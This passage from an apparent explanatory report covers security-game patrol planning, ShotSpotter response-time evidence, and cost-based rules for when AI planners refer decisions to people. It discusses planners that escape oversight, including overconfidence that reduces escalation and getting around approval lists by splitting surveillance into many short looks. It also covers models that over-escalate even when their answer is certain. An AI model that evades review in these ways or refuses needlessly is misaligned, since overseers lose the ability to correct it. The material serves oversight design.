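Software can also learn this behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty*, Venugopal, Bondi and colleagues (2020) trained three drones and two rangers by trial and error in a simulated park. The drones learned to scare a poacher off with lights, instead of calling for help, when the rangers were too far away to catch the poacher. In the main test with one poacher, the method scored −5.5, while four other ways of choosing starting positions scored between −14.1 and −15.4 (higher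 is better). Scores fell as drones became more likely to miss poachers and poachers became more likely to miss the lights. The simulated poachers chose each target by a fixed rule, so real poachers who adapt could do better against the same plan.

Good sensors can make patrolling unnecessary. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015) studied one patroller and an alarm system that detects an attack without showing exactly where it is. If the system never misses an attack and never raises a false alert, the patroller's best strategy is to wait in one well-chosen place and respond to alarms. Waiting remained best even when the system missed a fair number of attacks. Fire stations and docked drones work in roughly the same way. False alerts are a bigger problem, because an intruder may be able to cause them. If the port's officer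 always runs to an alert, someone can throw a bag over the fence in Zone A and then walk into Zone B.

### Plans that rest on a tie

At the best odds, the port's intruder is indifferent between the two zones. This is harmless when one side's gain is the other's loss, because the port loses 3.33 whichever zone the intruder chooses, but it can be dangerous when the two sides value things differently.

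Suppose the intruder still values the zones at 10 and 5, but the port would lose only 3 in Zone A and 30 in Zone B, where it stores fuel. On paper, the best plan still puts a lone officer in Zone A two thirds of the time. The intruder then expects to gain the same from either zone, but the port's expected loss is 1 if the intruder chooses Zone A and 20 if the intruder chooses Zone B. A cautious port would cut the officer's time in Zone A to 60%. This makes Zone A clearly more attractive to the intruder, and the port's expected loss there is 1.2.

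Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that if both sides' payoffs are random, then with probability one the defender's best commitment is either a fixed plan without a dangerous tie or a randomised plan with one. Most textbook solutions assume that ties break in the defender's favour. A buyer should ask how the plan's score changes if ties break in the attacker's favour.

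### Patrol planners at airports, harbours and parks

Security games have been used in practice for nearly two decades. One of the first notable deployments, according to Basilico and colleagues, was at Los Angeles International Airport, where ARMOR planned police checkpoints. PROTECT planned US Coast Guard patrols around ferries, bridges and crowded places. PAWS, which planned wildlife patrols, was still being tested in Uganda in 2015. Żychowski and colleagues later counted patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park among the successes of security games.

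In June 2026, Bulinski and colleagues still listed all three as deployed systems that had supported operational decisions, but did not report whether any remained in service. The systems are best treated as historical evidence that agencies will use randomised plans. They are much weaker evidence of how well such plans hold up over ten or fifteen years of staff changes and budget cuts.

### Robots per person at an oil complex

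In a security game the number of patrollers is usually given, but Khatim and Arief ask how many a site operator should employ. Their model simulates a Saudi petroleum complex with 50 sites to guard and 15 possible command centres. It selects which centres to open, which sites each one covers and how many people and robots to station there, at the lowest total cost. The most critical sites need a response within five minutes.

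Another constraint sets a minimum ratio of people to robots at each centre. At a ratio of 1:3, a centre with 30 robots needs at least ten people, while at 1:10 it needs at least three. Moving from 1:3 to 1:10 reportedly cuts costs by 27%.

| Minimum human-to-robot ratio | People | Robots | Robots per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 149 | 207 | 1.4 | $692,450 |
| 1:5 | 127 | 229 | 1.8 | $610,175 |
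| 1:10 | 98 | 256 | 2.6 | $508,000 |

The human supervision rule probably had little effect on the result, because both plans have more staff than it requires. With 207 robots, a rule of one person for every three robots requires about 69 people, and the plan has 149. With 256 robots, a 1:10 rule requires about 26, and the plan has 98. These totals are not quite conclusive, because the rule applies to each centre separately.

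The scenarios also made robots 10% and then 20% cheaper and changed the share of each site's work that people must do. The combined number of people and robots hardly changed (356, 356 and 354), which suggests that the model mostly swapped people for robots one for one as the required division of work shifted.

The costs and demands are synthetic, and the simulated sites face no intruder who adapts to the plan. The approach is still useful because it makes a staffing policy explicit enough to test. Khatim and Arief have published their code, so an operator could enter its own prices and then vary only the ratio. The model can't show whether one person can supervise ten robots properly, which depends on how many cases reach that person and how quickly.

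### When an alert claims an officer

The best evidence on how long callers wait when officers are responding to alerts comes from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects and locates gunfire.

In Chicago, software classified each sound and a reviewer at the company checked it. A police support centre then passed the alert to a dispatcher, who sent officers. Several people handled each alert, but the city had already made the important decision by ranking every confirmed alert as Priority 1, the same class as a 911 call about an imminent threat to life.

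Chicago turned on the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, between January 2017 and May 2018. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used this staggered rollout to compare changes in response times in districts that had just received sensors with changes over the same period in districts without them. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

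In Topper and Ferrazares's 2024 draft, officers were dispatched to Priority 1 calls after about five minutes on average and arrived after 13, so the delays come to roughly one minute for dispatch and a little under two for arrival. About 3% of calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means around three fewer arrests per thousand calls. Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical services, where an ambulance crew may have to wait for officers to make the scene safe.

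The delays are mostly explained by the officer time that alerts take up. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, and each occupied about three officers for around 20 minutes on the scene, for a total of about 75 officer-hours a day. In the draft, the dispatch delay was 27% on days when a district had few officers on duty and 14% when it had plenty. During the day shift, when alerts were rarer, the arrival delay was close to zero.

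The evidence has some weaknesses. The most violent districts got sensors first, so their response times might have slowed anyway, although response times had not visibly diverged in the year before activation. When Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never had sensors, the estimates stayed positive but lost statistical significance. About 45% of arrival times were missing, probably because officers forgot to log them. Dispatch times were complete, so the 22% figure for dispatch is more reliable than the estimate for arrival.

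Other cities ranked their alerts differently. Durham, North Carolina, treated gunfire alerts as level 2, the same as household burglar alarms, and they added only about 2% to citywide deployments at that level, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. In Detroit, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, a paper in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, found no significant change in police travel time. But if travel time is counted only from when an officer sets off, it excludes the minutes a dispatcher spends looking for a free officer, and much of Chicago's delay arose during that search.

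VerBruggen (2025) points out in a review for the Manhattan Institute that ranking alerts correctly against other urgent calls matters most when staff are scarce. A planner could compare expected losses case by case, as in the port. Suppose one patrol car is free, a gunfire alert has a 10% chance of leading to a victim, and a caller reports a fight with a 30% chance of serious injury. If the two outcomes are equally bad and police could prevent them equally often, the car should go to the fight, but a rule that every alert gets an officer at once would send it to the gunfire alert without comparing the two.

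### Earlier warning in Kansas City

Gunshot sensors seem to give police a head start. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports that alerts in Kansas City, Missouri, arrived on average 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. Many shootings produce no call, and the alert may then be the only way police find out.

The benefit of the head start is less clear. The National Institute of Justice, summarising Piza's research, reports that police responded faster to gunfire but did not solve more cases, and that the number of gunshot victims did not fall. Officers in Kansas City were 15% more likely to classify a ShotSpotter report as unfounded than a 911 call.

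Even the size of the head start depends on how response time is measured. According to Chicago police figures that Clauss reported in *The Rundown*, officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to respond to an alert alone and 10 minutes 48 seconds to respond to a 911 call alone. Those figures rely on arrival times that officers log themselves. South Side Weekly contrasted them with a study Piza co-wrote, which found an advantage of only about ten seconds in Chicago.

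The Kansas City and Chicago findings are compatible, because sensors can bring officers to gunfire sooner while making other callers wait longer. A department that measures only its response to alerts would record a success, so it also needs to track the calls that the alerts delay.

### After Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, which should have provided a test of what happens when the sensors are removed. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most serious calls, excluding gunshots, became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere.

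SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. It argued that the analysis compares a busy summer with a quiet winter, leaves out the gunshot calls that the system is designed for, and uses much safer neighbourhoods as a control group. It also pointed out that about two of the 4.2 minutes appeared in areas that never had sensors.

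The seasonal objection to the headline number is valid. The project's page also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, showing an improvement of 2.36 minutes in former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a gap of about a minute and a quarter. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable for finding out what happened to everyone else, but the comparison then can't show whether the system was worth having overall. The control group is a weakness because violent areas could have improved more for many other reasons.

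WBBM Newsradio reported that Vargas, the professor behind the analysis, told the city council much the same: "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers." The removal figures are consistent with the staggered-rollout study but add only a little to it.

The sensors may also save lives. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that they saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago by getting help to them faster. According to the company's summary, the Crime Lab put the chance of an effect that large at roughly three in four and published the estimate in a newspaper opinion piece. Even if the sensors save half that many people, a city might accept a minute's delay on other calls, or hire enough officers to avoid it. A city therefore can't judge the sensors by response times alone.

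### Records that confirm the patrol plan

A district that the planner rarely watches can look safe in the records, as in the warehouse example. The port example shows how such an error can persist.

Suppose each zone of the port has ten break-in attempts a month, and the port finds out about an attempt only if the officer is there. In the first month, by chance, the records show six attempts in Zone A and four in Zone B. The planner then gives Zone A 60% of the officer's time and, on average, the officer finds six attempts in Zone A and four in Zone B. The new records match the old ones, so the planner has no reason to change the split, even though the zones are equally risky.

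A greedier rule does worse. If the planner always sends the officer to the zone with the most recorded attempts, the officer goes only to Zone A from the second month on. After a year, the records contain 116 attempts in Zone A and four in Zone B.

Sensors can create the same illusion. In Durham, 57% of gunfire notifications in the pilot area came from ShotSpotter with no 911 call, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024), so the sensors more than doubled the count. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) reports that acoustic systems record two to four times as many shootings as 911 systems do. If a city puts microphones in half its districts, recorded gunfire will jump there even if the number of shootings hasn't changed. If the planner treats the jump as new crime, it will send more patrols to those districts.

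Calls from the public could serve as an independent check, but people may call less often once sensors are installed. A University of Michigan (2026) briefing cites an estimate that ShotSpotter reduced gunshot-related 911 calls in Detroit by 42.1%. Residents may be calling less because they assume the police already know about the gunfire.

The strength of these loops in a real police force is uncertain. They should be weak for murders, which are discovered regardless of where police patrol, and strong for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. Deterrence can also counteract the loops, because a visible patrol may prevent incidents it would otherwise have recorded.

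The simplest correction is to record coverage along with detections. Six detections in 60% of the time and four in 40% both work out at ten for full-time coverage, which shows that the zones are equal. This correction fails for a place that nobody visits, so the planner should keep sending some patrols everywhere regardless of the records. Randomised patrols already do this to some extent. The port's two-thirds plan leaves the officer in Zone B a third of the time, which is enough to notice if the records are wrong.

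The same kind of model can also help expose bias. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) describes a crime prediction algorithm that Rotaru and colleagues built from Chicago's records of past violent and property crime. They reported signs of socioeconomic bias in how the city enforces the law, and used them to argue for moving patrols according to need. No police department had deployed the algorithm at the time. A department that deployed it would have to decide whether to use it to direct patrols or to check where officers had been sent. To do both, the department would need some records that its own patrols had not produced.

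## Setting the rule for asking a person

Even a planner that sends drones and crews to sensible places will sometimes be wrong, and a person can often catch the mistake by reviewing the decision first. A public body needs a rule for when the planner must refer a decision to a person, so that the planner is supervised without a return to the conventional control room, where people handle every decision. The simplest rule compares the harm a mistake would do with the time and effort a review would take.

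### Deriving the threshold

Let c be the loss from asking a person, mostly the reviewer's time, and L the loss from a wrong action. A planner that is right with probability p and acts without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. It should ask whenever that loss is greater than c, which is when p is below the escalation threshold of 1 − c/L.

If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong action as a loss of 20, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A planner that is 90% sure would lose 2 on average by acting alone, so the review is worth having. At 98% the expected loss is 0.4, so the planner should go ahead.

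DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that this threshold uniquely minimises the expected cost if the planner is perfectly calibrated, so that it is right 95% of the time when it puts its chances at 95%. If the planner instead overstates its chances by ten percentage points, it stops asking when its true chance of being right is only 85%. Acting alone at that point loses 3 on average, three times the cost of a review.

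A planner needs different thresholds for different actions, because L depends on the action. In the warehouse example, the drone's pictures raised the estimated chance of a fire to 85%. If a needless trip by a fire engine costs as much as four reviews, the threshold for sending one is 0.75, so the planner can send it without approval. But if missing a fire costs as much as 200 reviews, the threshold for dismissing an alert is 0.995. A planner that estimates a 2% chance of fire should still ask a person before dismissing the alert, because its 98% confidence is below that threshold. A contract that sets a single confidence level for the whole system will probably be wrong for at least one of these actions.

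### When the reviewer may be wrong too

The basic formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q) × L, and the planner should ask only if p is below q − c/L. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Under the basic formula, a planner that is 92% sure would ask, even though the reviewer is less likely to be right and asking adds c to the loss.

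Shaikh (2026) derived this version in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one, but the algebra is the same for a person. Shaikh's experiment also shows why q is easy to overestimate. The larger model solved 81% of the 257 programming tasks, but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the small model failed.

Cases that are hard for a planner are probably often hard for people too, since both may be looking at the same blurred image. If the port's reviewers are right 90% of the time in general but only 75% on the cases that reach them, the threshold should be 0.70. A public body should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they get. Automation bias may lower that accuracy further if they see the planner's answer first.

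The formula justifies asking reviewers less often when they make more errors, so an agency that trains its reviewers badly could cite their error rate as a reason to bypass them.

### How many cases two people can review

The invented port has two reviewers, who each work a 480-minute shift and need three minutes per case. Together they can handle at most 960/3 = 320 cases. Because cases arrive unevenly, a queue forms well before the caseload reaches that limit.

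*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the standard queueing theory result that the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy. The table applies this result to the port, treating the two reviewers as one person working twice as fast and assuming that review times vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to the average.

| Share of time in use | Cases per shift | Average wait before review |
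|---|---|---|
| 70% | 224 | 3.5 minutes |
| 80% | 256 | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 288 | 13.5 minutes |
| 95% | 304 | 28.5 minutes |

Increasing the load from 224 cases to 304 makes the average wait about eight times as long. At the full capacity of 320, the queue would keep growing. A load of 70%, or 224 cases, is a reasonable target for a control room where minutes matter.

When there are too many cases, reviewers can leave some unexamined or spend less time on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence on the second response from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The port's reviewers could likewise spend one minute per case instead of three, and the log would still show that a person had approved everything.

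*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage is an operating policy only if it comes with the expected number of cases people will have to handle. A contract that specifies "0.95" should also include "about 200 cases a shift", so that someone can check the workload against the staff rota.

### How understaffing changes the rule

Suppose that on a busy night the port's planner makes 800 decisions. Its chance of being wrong is less than 5% on 400 of them, between 5% and 20% on 176, and more than 20% on 224. The 0.95 threshold sends the last two groups, 400 cases in total, to the reviewers, who would need 1,200 minutes to check them but have 960.

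Each review now costs more than the reviewer's pay, because it delays or displaces another review. Economists call this extra cost a shadow price. If the shadow price is 3, a review costs 4 in total, and with perfect reviewers the planner should tolerate an error probability of up to 4/20 = 20% instead of 5%. The caseload then falls to 224, which two people can handle comfortably.

The queue looks healthy again, but 176 decisions that the port's original rule would have sent to a person now go ahead without one. If the planner is wrong on 10% of them, it will make about 18 extra mistakes a night, at a cost of about 350. The number of people on shift determined that a 20% chance of error was acceptable, without any official deciding it.

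Reviewing all 400 cases at a 70% load would take four people. If pay is the only cost of a review, the two extra reviewers would cost 320 a night, so on nights this busy they would save about as much as they cost. The port can only make that comparison if someone notices that the threshold has moved.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, proved for a general model of this kind that the optimal policy sends fewer cases to people as the queue gets longer. When the software becomes less reliable, for example because fog obscures the cameras' view, the optimal policy sends more cases to people, provided that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. They also found that if the cases a safety standard reserves for people arrive faster on average than people can review them, no policy can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing forever. If the port's safety standard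 really does require a person for all 400 cases every night, the port is in this position and would have to hire more reviewers or take on less work.

Human reviewers may adjust in the same way without any instruction. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the delay to other cases checks fewer outputs as the queue grows. In one calculation, as risky outputs became more common, the error probability at which a check was worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers became less careful despite the greater risk. These results are for rational reviewers, and tired ones could easily do worse.

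Software can also make the adjustment automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that raises its permitted error rate when review capacity runs short. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable uses customer-service agents with escalation thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight.

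This is harmless enough for restaurant bookings, but a public body should set a minimum level of human review that the planner can't lower, and decide in advance what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. An emergency service can't slow down its callers, so it would need extra reviewers on call or low-priority work it can pause, such as routine drone patrols.

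### Sharing reviewers between many questions

A planner with access to every waiting question can also use its reviewers better, which is one of the stronger arguments for concentration. Wang and colleagues modelled several AI agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do other work.

They proved that no priority score calculated from one task alone always puts the questions in the best order. In their example, the person should answer the more urgent of two questions first. Adding a third task, which only the person can resolve, reverses that order. The agent with the urgent question will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the third task. A planner at the port could similarly send the drone to look at a suspicious boat while the reviewers work on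 a question that no camera can answer.

Wang and colleagues then built a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask a person. They also tried it with language-model agents making purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it saved 11% compared with a policy that ignored congestion, though this test used only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely among them. It saved little or nothing when the person was always available. Their model assumes that every human answer is correct.

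Reviewers also differ in what they are good at. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when each person or model can take only a fixed share of the cases, the best rule subtracts a penalty for using each one's capacity from their expected accuracy, then assigns the case to whoever has the highest result. Suppose one reviewer is right on 95% of thermal images and 85% of intruder alerts, while a colleague is right on 80% of both. If the first reviewer has time for only half the cases, that reviewer should take the thermal images, where the advantage is larger. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested a related method on nine simulated fraud analysts with individual workload limits, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

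The gains come from coordination, as with the port's joint patrol plan, so separate planners could get much of the same benefit by sending their questions to one shared queue.

### Do language models know when to ask?

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely the planner is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on real records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

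Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and made a prediction. The case usually came with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model had to choose between implementing its prediction and escalating to a person. The researchers varied the hint to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

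The implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%. At the low end, GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead on odds only slightly better than even. At the high end, the fitted escalation rate for two models never fell to 50%, so they would mostly escalate even with a perfect hint. A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

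The researchers also used trials without hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by up to 27 on some toxic comments.

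In the next test, models were told that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. The table shows how often two of the models then chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
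| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on worked examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. But without the hint, it could not reliably estimate its own accuracy. It made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

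Newer models have overtaken all eight, and the tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions with known costs, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to planners on sale today. The variation between models matters more, because an agency that replaces one model with another could change how often the planner refers decisions to staff without changing the written rule. The agency should therefore repeat a test like this one after every update.

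Confident mistakes are harder to deal with than general overconfidence. In Shaikh's simulation, some cases that were going to fail looked exactly like successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed to a person also fell, from 47% to 37%. The planner would have seemed to need less help to a manager who watched only the number of questions.

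### Where a cost rule fails

For very rare disasters, the rule needs a more accurate probability estimate than the evidence can support. If a mistake does as much harm as a million reviews, the confidence threshold is 0.999999, and someone has to establish that the planner's confidence is accurate to one part in a million. Evidence of that kind accumulates slowly. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, points out that 40 checks without a disagreement only show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 7%. By the same arithmetic, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a disagreement.

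The rule also ignores anyone whose losses are missing from L. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system that decides when a content moderator should check a language model's verdict. They estimated L, the cost of a mistake, from the business lost when customers leave, and set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that. The basic formula then gives a threshold of 0.36, although in their tests the best setting was usually near 0.5. Their estimate counts a person who sees a hateful video only as a customer who might leave. If including the harm to viewers made L ten times as large, the formula would give about 0.94. For a police drone, the people left out of L are likely to be those it films.

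Some harms arguably should not be given a numerical value at all. Suppose a planner may follow a suspect home with a drone, and the agency assigns a value of 20 to the harm of wrongly following an innocent person. A planner that is 96% sure can then follow people without asking, and about four in every hundred will be innocent. When reviewers are busy and the tolerated error rises to 20%, as many as twenty in every hundred could be innocent. Even someone who accepts the first number might object that a person's privacy shouldn't depend on how many reviewers are available. The law may also require a person to be involved regardless of the calculation.

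Delay can make the formula produce absurd results. At a 95% load, a case at the port waits 28.5 minutes. If each minute of waiting adds 0.5 to the loss from asking, that loss rises from 1 to about 15, and the threshold falls to 0.24. The planner would then act even when it was probably wrong, because waiting would be worse.

In an emergency, a system can often start a reversible action and ask a person at the same time. A fire engine can leave immediately, and a reviewer can recall it two minutes later. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed control system for AI agents, ties the time allowed for a human response to the period in which an action can still be undone. This works for fire engines and drones, but not for a missile that has already hit its target.

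People may also need to step in before the planner refers a case to them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human help was much less effective once a customer had become upset. Staff who stepped in before the software called them resolved problems effectively and partly repaired the customer's mood. They may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue, which would bias the comparison. The finding is still a good reason to let a dispatcher open any case on the screen, including those the planner has marked as settled.

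### Lists of actions that always need a person

The main alternative to a cost rule is a fixed list of actions that always need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two. Its agent must ask a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over a set budget.

A large penalty in the planner's formula is a poor substitute for a list of forbidden actions. If the formula subtracts 1,000 for sending an armed drone across a border, a plan with an estimated benefit of 1,001 will still go ahead. For this reason, Besanson argues that finite penalties can't generally replace hard limits, which the software must check before it acts. In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson's system broke no hard limits as long as its checks recognised every forbidden action, but violations returned once the checks made errors.

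The next table applies both approaches to some invented cases, with the cost of a mistake measured in reviews.

| Proposed action | Planner's chance of being right | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Cost rule | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a fire engine to a likely fire | 85% | 4 | 0.75 | Act | Act |
| Dismiss a warm patch | 98% | 200 | 0.995 | Ask | Ask, because of the cost rule |
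| Follow a suspect home with a drone | 96% | 20 | 0.95 | Act | Ask |
| Send an armed drone to inspect a lorry near a border | 99% | 50 | 0.98 | Act | Ask |

The list catches the last two cases without anyone having to price privacy or conflict escalation.

Lists of actions that need approval also have gaps. Dismissing the warm patch would probably never be listed, because doing nothing rarely looks like an action that needs approval. A planner can also reach a listed result through unlisted steps. If continuous surveillance of one person needs approval but a two-minute look does not, the planner can watch someone for an hour by taking thirty short looks. Someone also has to classify each action, and the right classification may depend on what happens next. Sending the last available engine across town seems reversible, but the engine may be too far away to help if a house catches fire five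 minutes later.

Long lists also take up reviewers' time. If every drone launch needs approval and the port makes 250 launches a night, those approvals alone exceed the 224 cases that two people can handle at a 70% load, and most will be for routine flights. A short list of grave or irreversible actions, with a cost rule for everything else, seems most sensible. Both should be in the kind of small, separate mechanism that Foster proposes for hard limits, where the planner can't edit them.

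*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, asks who should bear primary responsibility for setting the threshold. The possible answers include the AI company, a regulator, the hospital and the clinician who will do the reviewing. A vendor has an interest in a planner that rarely interrupts anyone, and an overworked reviewer may share it. For a police force or fire service, the public body that answers for the mistakes should set the costs, the floor and the list, and publish as much of them as it safely can.

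### Auditing the cases that nobody saw

A planner that chooses which cases to escalate also chooses how much supervision it gets. This can go wrong even if the planner has no intention of avoiding scrutiny. If it becomes overconfident, it sends fewer cases to people, so they have fewer chances to notice the problem.

The reviewed cases alone don't show how many mistakes went unreviewed. Suppose the port's planner makes 80 mistakes in 800 decisions and sends 224 cases to reviewers, including 60 of the mistakes. The other 20 are among the 576 unreviewed decisions, an error rate of about 3.5%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates this rate in general as the overall error rate times the share of errors that go unreviewed, divided by the share of cases that go unreviewed. Here that is 0.10 × 0.25 / 0.72. The port knows only the last of these numbers. To estimate the other two, it has to check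 some of the unreviewed cases.

The solution is to have people judge a random sample of the cases that the planner did not escalate. A 5% sample would be about 29 cases a night, or 87 minutes of work. After ten nights the port would have checked about 290 cases. If the true error rate were 3.5%, it would have found about ten mistakes. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below roughly 1%.

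At a 70% load, those 87 minutes of auditing reduce the number of escalated cases the reviewers can handle from 224 to 195. On a busy night, the audit will be the first thing a supervisor wants to cancel, so the agency should reserve the time in advance.

A simulation of SNAP, the US food-aid programme, suggests that it helps to review cases that software does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only the cases an AI system flagged with also carrying out ordinary reviews of the rest. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle find, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when ordinary reviews were added.

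Operators can also use audits to decide how much authority to give a planner in the first place. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting software act alone only on the types of cases where recent random audits support doing so, and leaving the rest to human analysts. A fire service could let a planner dismiss rooftop alerts in dry weather, where it has hundreds of audited cases, and keep a person involved in fog until it has audited more foggy cases.

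The sample has to be random, and something other than the planner has to draw it after the planner has made its decisions. Otherwise the planner could treat audited cases differently. A second AI model is not a full substitute for human auditors. In the code-review study, another model agreed with all 40 judgements it rechecked, but the study does not count this as verification, because two models can make the same mistake.

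A random sample will usually miss rare, serious decisions. If the planner follows two people home in a night without human approval, a 5% sample of decisions will miss both cases about nine times in ten. An agency should therefore check every decision of that kind and sample the routine ones.

If the planner wrongly dismisses a warm patch and sends nobody, a reviewer the next morning has only the same thermal image to look at and may repeat the error. A few audits should therefore happen on the night itself, by flying a drone to a roof that the planner has decided to ignore. The sample should also include images that scored below the detection software's cut-off, which never reach the planner and so can't be referred to a person.

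## Making human review effective

Referring the right cases to a person helps only if the person can judge them properly and the judgement takes effect. In October 2025, staff in a Maryland school district reviewed an AI system's gun alert, correctly decided that there was no gun, and cancelled the alert. Police still arrived 17 minutes later and drew their guns on four teenagers.

### What a reviewer needs

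A reviewer needs enough time to read the planner's proposal and check the facts behind it. A dispatcher who can call the warehouse's night guard before the fire engine leaves has a real chance of finding out about the faulty ventilation unit.

The night guard also provides independent information, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the planner. A dispatcher who sees only "85% chance of fire" can't do much except agree. Seeing the thermal image helps, though the image may mislead the dispatcher for the same reason it misled the software.

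Competent reviewers know how the system tends to fail. The Army had taught the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado very little about this. Reviewers also need regular practice at judging cases without the system's help, or they may lose the skill that the review depends on.

Human reviewers need the power to refuse a proposal and must not be penalized for using it. If refusing requires a supervisor's signature, a reviewer may be unable to refuse in time at 3 am when the supervisor is asleep. Small differences in effort probably matter too. If accepting a proposal takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page form, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept.

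Finally, the reviewer's decision has to reach everyone who may act on the alert, including people who heard about it second-hand. This is easy to forget because the reviewer's screen shows the case as closed whether or not anyone else knows.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert software to search security-camera images for guns. Omnilert's staff check the detections first and forward the ones that look credible. District safety staff then validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

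On 20 October 2025, football practice at Kenwood High School ended at about 6:30 pm, and the coach handed out bags of Doritos. Taki Allen, who was 16, ate his outside with three friends while they waited for a ride home.

Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 pm. The fullest account of what followed is the complaint in a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos* (Winer, 2026) summarises the complaint, on which no court has ruled. According to the complaint, the software was 90% confident that Allen was holding a firearm, and the company's reviewers confirmed the threat. The Baltimore Banner, citing findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported that the alert went to five people from the school system and ten from the county police.

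Between 7:05 and 7:06, two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The complaint says that they saw a bag of chips and that the cancellation went to every recipient in a second text message.

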